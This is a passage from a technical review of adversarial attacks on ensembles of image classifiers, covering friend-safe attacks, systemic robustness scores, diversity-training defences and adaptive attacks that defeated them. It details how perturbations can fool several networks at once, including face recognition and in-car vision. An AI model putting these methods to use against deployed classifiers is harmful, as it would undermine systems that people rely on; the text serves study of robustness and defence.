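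Both explanations could be partly right, and one experiment would help considerably to separate them. Researchers would use the same images and target label to fool one, two, three and then four networks, adding to the same set each time and protecting none. The smallest perturbation that works can't shrink as networks are added, so if the measured size still fell, the attack would be failing to find it. If the size rose, the original curve probably fell because Khan and colleagues had removed a protected network at each step. A second sequence would fool one network throughout while protecting zero, one, two and three others, to measure directly how much distortion protection adds.

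The printed examples cover only parts of both sequences. With no networks protected, the perturbation size rose from 29.45 when one network was fooled to 31.02 when four were. Protecting zero, one and three networks gave sizes of 29.45, 33.53 and 37.96. Both trends favour the explanation based on protection. But these are single examples, the first used the unmodified attack, and the first two may have had target labels other than 9.

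### The friend-safe attack and its successors

Two years earlier, *Friend-safe evasion attack* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2018) tested one enemy classifier and one friendly one. Its attack changes the image to make the friend more likely to classify it correctly and the enemy less likely to. It both fooled the enemy and left the friend correct on 100% of images.

| Dataset | Distortion, targeted | Distortion, untargeted | Increase for choosing the label |
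|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.18 | 1.54 | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.02 | 27.61 | 78% |

The two datasets probably use different pixel scales, because Carlini and Wagner needed less L2 distortion on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The increases in the last column don't depend on the scale. These figures don't show how much distortion the friend adds, because that would require knowing the distortion of the same attack on the enemy alone.

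A later attack on the face recognition system FaceNet did less well. *Face Friend-Safe Adversarial Example on Face Recognition System* (2019) reports that the attack fooled the enemy system 92.2% of the time and left the friend system correct 91.4% of the time, with a distortion of 64.22. If both rates cover the same images, the attack achieved both results on 83.6% to 91.4% of them.

When the size of the perturbation is fixed, protecting a friendly model lowers the attack's success rate. In *One-Pixel Adversarial Example that Is Safe for Friendly DNNs* (2019), the attacker may change only one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image. Protecting a friendly model lowered the success rate from 15% to 13.5% for targeted attacks and from 33.5% to 26.0% for untargeted ones, the latter a relative drop of more than a fifth.

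### Protection within a larger budget

Oh, Fritz and Schiele (2017), in *Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection*, studied the photo-sharing case with networks that recognise people in pictures from Flickr. Their attack adds the losses of the networks it aims to fool and subtracts the losses of those that should stay correct. The test set had 4,820 cropped heads of 366 people, and the L2 budgets are on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

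| Networks fooled | Networks protected | L2 budget | Recognition by fooled networks | Recognition by protected networks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | None | 1,000 | 4.0% | – |
| GoogLeNet | AlexNet | 1,000 | 8.7% | 83.8% → 97.9% |
| AlexNet, ResNet-152 | VGG, GoogLeNet | 1,000 | 17.7% | 87.0% → 97.7% |
| AlexNet, ResNet-152 | VGG, GoogLeNet | 2,000 | 3.8% | 87.0% → 97.8% |

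Protecting AlexNet roughly doubled the share of people that GoogLeNet still recognised. The share was higher still when the perturbation had to fool AlexNet and ResNet-152 while protecting two other networks, but Oh and colleagues didn't test this attack without the protection, so fooling a second network may account for some of the rise. Doubling the distortion budget brought recognition back down to 3.8%, so this attack needed at most twice the budget to do about as well as the attack on GoogLeNet alone.

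Belavadi and colleagues found a larger loss with networks that perform different tasks on the same celebrity photographs. An L2 attack that didn't have to protect any other classifier reduced the accuracy of the gender and glasses classifiers to 16.5% and 13.8%. It also reduced the accuracy of an age classifier, which it didn't target, from 85.7% to 63.7%. When the attack had to protect the age classifier, the accuracy of the gender and glasses classifiers fell only to 47.3% and 28.0%.

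The protected age classifier ended up 97.3% accurate, well above where it started, and the protected networks of Oh and colleagues improved in the same way. Part of this improvement comes from images that the protected models had originally got wrong, which the attack had to correct. The effort beyond that is avoidable. Both attacks keep rewarding a protected model for a larger lead after it is already correct, which uses up distortion just as a sum of losses without a cutoff does. A loss that acts only when a protected model comes close to its boundary would probably leave more of the distortion budget for fooling the other models.

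## How the similarity and robustness of the models change the cost

Fooling a set of models can take a large perturbation because one model is hard to fool even on its own, or because the models are equally hard to fool but each in a different direction. Either case can produce the same joint distortion, as in these two invented sets of four linear models.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary distances (L2) | 1, 1, 1 and 4 | 2, 2, 2 and 2 |
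| Alignment between every pair | 0.5 | 0 |
| Smallest perturbation that fools all four | 4 | 4 |
| Smallest perturbation after removing one model | 1.22 (without the robust one) | 3.46 (without any one) |

In set 1, the perturbation that fools the robust model also moves the image 2 units towards each of the other boundaries. Those boundaries are 1 unit away, so fooling the other three models requires no extra distortion. In set 2, each model alone needs a distortion of 2, and fooling all four needs a distortion of 4 because the directions to their boundaries are perpendicular. The ratio of the joint distortion to the largest boundary distance is therefore 1 for set 1 and 2 for set 2.

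Defenders have tried to make models both more robust and less similar. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images with their correct labels, is meant to move the model's decision boundary further from the images. Diversity training is meant to make different models vulnerable to perturbations in different directions.

### Counting inputs instead of distortion

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues approach the second cause with their count of attacked versions at a fixed budget. For a pool of M models, they define systemic adversarial robustness as

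(the smallest number of attacked versions that together fool at least a share 1 − δ of the models) / M

A model counts as fooled if at least one version fools it. With 20 models and a required share of 85%, the attacker has to fool 17. If three versions together fool that many, the score is 3/20, or 0.15. The lowest possible score for this pool is 0.05, when a single version is enough. If no set of versions can fool enough models, the score is 1.

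That last rule does not distinguish between the two causes. With a budget of 2.5, sets 1 and 2 both score 1 when the attacker has to fool all four models, set 1 because nothing within the budget fools the robust model, and set 2 because every model needs its own version. When the attacker has to fool only three of the four, set 1 needs one version (0.25) and set 2 needs three (0.75).

When models are harder to fool together, an attacker needs either more inputs at a fixed budget or a larger perturbation for a single input. An attacker who can use k versions of the input can divide n models into k groups, so each version has to fool only n/k of them. For perpendicular linear models with equal boundary distances d, this lowers the required distortion from d√n to d√(n/k). The alignment formula gives the other columns of this table for 20 models, in multiples of d.

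| Attacked versions allowed | Alignment 0 | Alignment 0.1 | Alignment 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.47 | 2.63 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 3.16 | 2.29 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.26 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a budget of 2d, the attacker needs five versions of the image if the models are perpendicular, four at an alignment of 0.1 and one at 0.5. A pool of models that requires more versions at a given budget should therefore also require a larger perturbation when the attacker can send only one image. Using several versions in place of a larger perturbation works only if different systems can receive different images, or if each system receives all of them. It doesn't help against a defence that shows a single image to all its models and compares their answers.

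### The greedy estimate

Nobody can check every collection of attacked images, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues build a collection step by step. They attack all the models together, remove the ones the attack fools, and repeat with the rest until they have fooled enough models. If a joint attack fools none of the remaining models, they attack a single model instead.

They also bound the error of this procedure. Suppose the target is to fool τ models, and each joint attack fools at least a fraction α of the models that the best possible attack would fool. The estimated number of versions is then at most 1 + (ln τ)/α times the true minimum. For 17 models, that is 3.8 times if α = 1 and 6.7 times if α = 0.5. Researchers can't observe α, so they can't use the bound to work out how far off a given estimate is.

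The joint attack on images is PGD with 40 steps and three random starts. It raises the average cross-entropy of the models not yet fooled, with equal weights and no cutoff, and keeps the result from the start that ends with the highest average. Equal weights can miss perturbations that fool every model, as they did in the MNIST tests of Wang and colleagues, so the estimated score of a varied pool could be well above its true score.

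### Three pools of MNIST classifiers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared three pools of 20 classifiers. They counted a model as fooled when the perturbation changed its prediction.

| Pool | Networks | What differs between them | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low diversity | Fully connected, one hidden layer of 256 units | Random starting weights | 98.0% |
| Medium diversity | The same design | Also the training samples, image distortions during training and regularisation | 98.3% |
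| High diversity | 16 convolutional and 4 fully connected | Also the design | 99.2% |

The high-diversity pool scored substantially higher than the other two at an L∞ budget of 0.05 (on a 0 to 1 scale), the smallest the paper discusses, and it kept its advantage as the budget grew. The paper gives the scores only as curves, so the ordering is clearer than the size of the differences.

Either different weak directions or greater robustness in the individual models would explain this ordering. A budget of 0.05 is small for MNIST, less than a third of what Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack needed on average, though untargeted attacks need less. An image scores 1 if no attack within 0.05 fools enough of the convolutional networks, whatever the angles between the models. The advantage at larger budgets is better evidence of different directions, because attacks on single models fail less often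 at those budgets.

### Twenty students of one teacher

The distillation experiment mentioned earlier separates the two causes better. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST to 99.5% accuracy and used its predictions to label another 240,000 handwritten digits. They then trained the 20 high-diversity classifiers on those labels and attacked them on 1,000 MNIST test images.

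The students were still about as hard to fool one at a time, so their boundaries had apparently not moved much closer to the images. Attacking fewer versions was enough to fool the pool, most likely because the students' weak directions had become better aligned.

It is less clear that the teacher caused this. A teacher this accurate should label most digits correctly, so the students were in effect also training on the same large set of extra images. Training them on those images with the true labels would show how much of the effect comes from shared data, but the paper describes no such test. Its image experiments also use only MNIST, so they don't show whether photograph classifiers behave the same way. In pools of six and eight language models, distillation from DeepSeek-R1 and then Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the estimated score for breaking every model by 47% and 29%.

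### Training models to fail differently

Several training methods try to do the reverse and push a group of models apart. They differ in what they add to the loss.

Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), works on the models' outputs. It keeps the usual cross-entropy for each model and adds two rewards. The first is for entropy in the combined prediction, which is higher when probability is spread over many labels. The second is for differences in how the models spread probability over the wrong labels. To measure these, ADP removes the leading label from each model's probabilities, scales what remains to length 1, and takes the squared volume that these vectors span. Suppose two models both recognise a 3. If one gives all its remaining probability to 8 and the other gives all of its to 5, the vectors are perpendicular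 and the volume is 1. If both give it all to 8, the volume is zero. Leaving out the leading label lets the models disagree about the wrong labels while still agreeing on the right one.

ADP should therefore make it harder for one perturbation to give every model the same wrong label, but it has no term that directly stops the perturbation from giving each model a different wrong label.

The gradient alignment loss (GAL), from *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019), adds a training penalty that grows with the cosines between the models' gradients. A larger weight λ on this penalty makes the models more robust but less accurate on ordinary images. In the linear formula, lowering the alignment of three models from 0.5 to 0 raises the joint distortion by 41%. But the ImageNet networks that Liu and colleagues measured had alignments of about 0.02 without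 such training. For three models like those, lowering the alignment to 0 would add only 2%, and large gains would require negative alignments, which get harder to achieve as the number of models grows.

A penalty on gradients at the original image also does little to constrain the gradients a few steps away. *TRS* (2021) therefore combines the gradient penalty with a penalty that makes each model smoother. A smooth model's gradients change slowly as the image moves, so if two models' gradients start out perpendicular, they should stay nearly perpendicular over a longer distance.

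*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) changes the training images instead of adding a penalty. Given a picture of a truck and a picture of a cat, the method searches for a slightly altered truck picture that produces nearly the same activity in one of model A's hidden layers as the cat picture does. A is likely to classify the altered picture as a cat, although a person still sees a truck. The method then trains the other models to label this picture "truck", and repeats the process with each model in turn. The loss for model i is the sum of its cross-entropy on the altered images made from all the other models, using the labels a person would give.

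DVERGE leaves A vulnerable to its own altered images and only trains the other models not to share the weakness, whereas adversarial training would have trained A on those images. Yang and colleagues argue that DVERGE preserves more accuracy on ordinary images because each model can keep using some features that are predictive but easy to disturb. They designed DVERGE to defend against transfer attacks.

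Newer methods have similar aims. *Learning from Peers* (2025) describes the field as seeking diverse outputs and less transfer between models, and cites a recent method that makes the models' internal representations less similar.

### What stronger attacks found

The original tests of ADP looked encouraging. With five ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 and an L∞ budget of 0.01, the ADP ensemble classified 44.2% of images correctly under a PGD attack, compared with 37.4% for an ordinary ensemble. Accuracy without an attack was almost unchanged.

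*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) retested the strongest released ADP ensemble, whose reported accuracy was 48.4% at the same budget. The original attacks had used ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel could reach the limit only if all ten steps moved it the same way. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times from random starting points cut it to 7%. The researchers then used an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. Repeating it cut accuracy to 0%.

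Two other defences in the same work did little better. One gave each network a different yes-or-no task and decoded the answers into a label. Its accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from a reported 57% to under 5% after the researchers removed a numerically unstable calculation that had spoiled the gradients. The other took a majority vote of three networks that stored their numbers with different precision. PGD on the average of their probabilities reduced its accuracy to 1.5% at the same budget.

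The attacks had to fool only each defence's combined answer, so none of these figures is a joint success rate.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) report results in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that allow an estimate of how often one perturbation fools several DVERGE-trained networks at once. They used three ResNet-20s trained with DVERGE and picked one at random to classify each image. Each network stayed about 87% accurate on attacks made against the others, but attacks made against the network itself fooled it every time. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, the randomly picked network was correct 43.36% of the time under PGD on the expected loss and 14.88% of the time under their own attack, ARC.

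The accuracy of a random pick is the average share of networks that remain correct, so an image counts as at least a third correct if any of the three networks classifies it correctly. Since that accuracy was 14.88%, at least one network can have stayed correct on at most 3 × 14.88%, or 44.6%, of images. ARC's perturbations therefore fooled all three networks on at least 55% of images, including any they misclassified without an attack. In the same work, PGD fooled a single adversarially trained ResNet-20 on 54% of images at that budget. Despite the low transfer between them, three networks trained to fail differently were about as easy to fool together as one network trained to resist attacks.

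### Why the usual attack misses

PGD on the expected loss follows a weighted sum of the models' gradients. If two linear models have perpendicular boundaries 1 unit away and the budget is 1.2, the attack moves 0.85 units towards each boundary and fools neither model. Using the whole budget to move towards one boundary would have fooled half the ensemble. If the gradients cancel, the attack stops moving. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that training methods that make the models' gradients point in different directions can therefore make a random ensemble appear more robust than it is.

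ARC takes the models one at a time, starting with those the defence picks most often. For each, it estimates the nearest boundary much as DeepFool does and adds a step in that direction long enough to cross it. It keeps the change only if the ensemble's average accuracy doesn't rise. For two-label linear models that all classify the original input correctly, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC finds a perturbation that fools at least one model whenever one exists within the budget. They don't claim that it finds the best one.

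They tested another random defence with two ResNet-20s, the first adversarially trained and the second trained on attacks against the first. Under PGD, the defence classified 61.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. This rose slightly to 62.95% when the attacker kept the highest-loss result of ten random starts, so a higher average loss doesn't guarantee that more models fail. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues choose among random starts in the same way, which is another reason to treat their scores as upper estimates.

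| Defence (CIFAR-10) | L∞ budget | Accuracy, weaker attack | Accuracy, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, averaged | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Different tasks, decoded | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| DVERGE, random pick of three | 8/255 | 43.4% | 14.9% |
| Adversarial training, random pick of two | 8/255 | 61.1% | 40.7% |

### Adversarially trained and mixed sets

Adversarially trained networks are harder to fool individually, but their failures seem to overlap heavily. Dbouk and Shanbhag attacked five such CIFAR-10 networks separately, using PGD with a budget of 8/255, and fooled each on 48% to 54% of images. If four networks each failed on half the images independently, one perturbation would fool all four on about 6% of images. With the same budget, Bui and colleagues fooled all four of their adversarially trained networks, which had different designs, on 38%.

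The comparison is rough because the two groups each trained their own networks, and both counts include images that the networks mislabel without an attack. Still, 38% is much closer to 50% than to 6%. Adversarial training appears to increase each network's boundary distance, but the networks still share much of their weakness. One plausible reason is that it steers networks towards features that people also use, which would be similar for every network trained on the same pictures.

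This would put such sets closer to set 1, with most of the joint distortion coming from the hardest network. But neither group reports the smallest distortion both for one network and for several, so the increase per added network remains unmeasured.

There is less evidence on sets that mix designs. The high-diversity MNIST pool and the mobile ImageNet networks both seemed harder to fool jointly than sets of a single design, but neither comparison isolated the effect of design. Neither Bui and colleagues nor Dbouk and Shanbhag included a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. If transformers and convolutional networks have poorly aligned gradients, the linear estimate predicts a larger joint perturbation for a mixed set, but testing that prediction requires a joint attack. Low transfer from one type to the other wouldn't be enough to confirm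 it, as the DVERGE networks show.

### Picking one model at random

How much it helps to pick a model at random depends on why the joint distortion is high. Suppose the attacker has a budget of 2.5 against each of the two sets at the start of this section. In set 1, one perturbation fools the three fragile models, so a uniform random pick is right 25% of the time, while always using the robust model would be right every time. In set 2, the attacker can fool any model that is used alone, but no perturbation within the budget fools two at once, so a random pick is right at least 75% of the time.

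Published defences look more like set 1. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested ten combinations of network and norm on CIFAR-10, and in all ten the random pair of networks was less accurate under ARC than its adversarially trained member alone. The defender in those tests used the adversarially trained network about 90% of the time, and using it every time gave the best result. The DVERGE trio lost even more accuracy.

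These results come from attacks, which can show that a defence fails but can't prove that it works. In *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020) give a method for proving it. The method encodes the networks as constraints and either finds a randomised attack that reaches a given success rate against every network or proves that none exists within an L1 budget. Like Perdomo and Singer, they show that their version of the problem is NP-hard. They tested the method on MNIST and traffic signs using networks with only two labels, and proofs for large image classifiers would be far more demanding.

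### Comparing the models' answers

Either cause protects a system that raises an alarm when its models disagree. In either set, a perturbation smaller than 4 leaves at least one model correct, so if it fools any of the others, the models disagree and the alarm goes off.

The distortion needed to fool several ordinary networks at once is still tiny. Megyeri and colleagues made six ImageNet networks give the same wrong label with root-mean-square changes of less than 1.75 out of 255. Few people would notice the changes, even if the extra models had tripled the distortion. Comparing the models' outputs is therefore weak protection on its own against an attacker who knows all the models. It should work better with adversarially trained networks, since the best attack of Bui and colleagues left at least one network correct on 62% of CIFAR-10 images, even though the wrong labels did not have to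 match.

Keeping the models secret can add more protection than the extra distortion needed to fool them. Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, consider a manufacturer that installs the same network in every car. Each car then makes its own private copies by perturbing the network's parameters and retraining. In preliminary measurements with 20 new networks trained from scratch, Carlini-Wagner attacks built on one base network fooled a single new network 7% of the time on MNIST and traffic signs and 17% on CIFAR-10. The 20 networks disagreed on 51% of the attacked images. When they all agreed, they were correct 99.5% of the time.

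The attacker in those measurements used only the base network. Song and colleagues assume that an attacker may also have the training data, and such an attacker could train 20 copies and attack them jointly. Liu and colleagues found on ImageNet that perturbations made on many models transfer better, so the measurements probably overstate the protection against such an attacker. Song and colleagues observe that an attacker might fool every member of an earlier defence that used three to six known models. They also found that transfer rose with distortion.

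An alarm can go off when there is no attack. In the selection by Ozbulak and colleagues, seven ImageNet networks were all correct on only 38% of validation images, and a rule that requires unanimity would flag many of the others. Song and colleagues allow for this with an adjustable threshold for agreement. An attacker may also want to set off the alarm, which takes only enough distortion to fool the most fragile model. In set 1, that distortion is 1 instead of 4. If the system sends flagged images to a person, each one takes up that person's attention.
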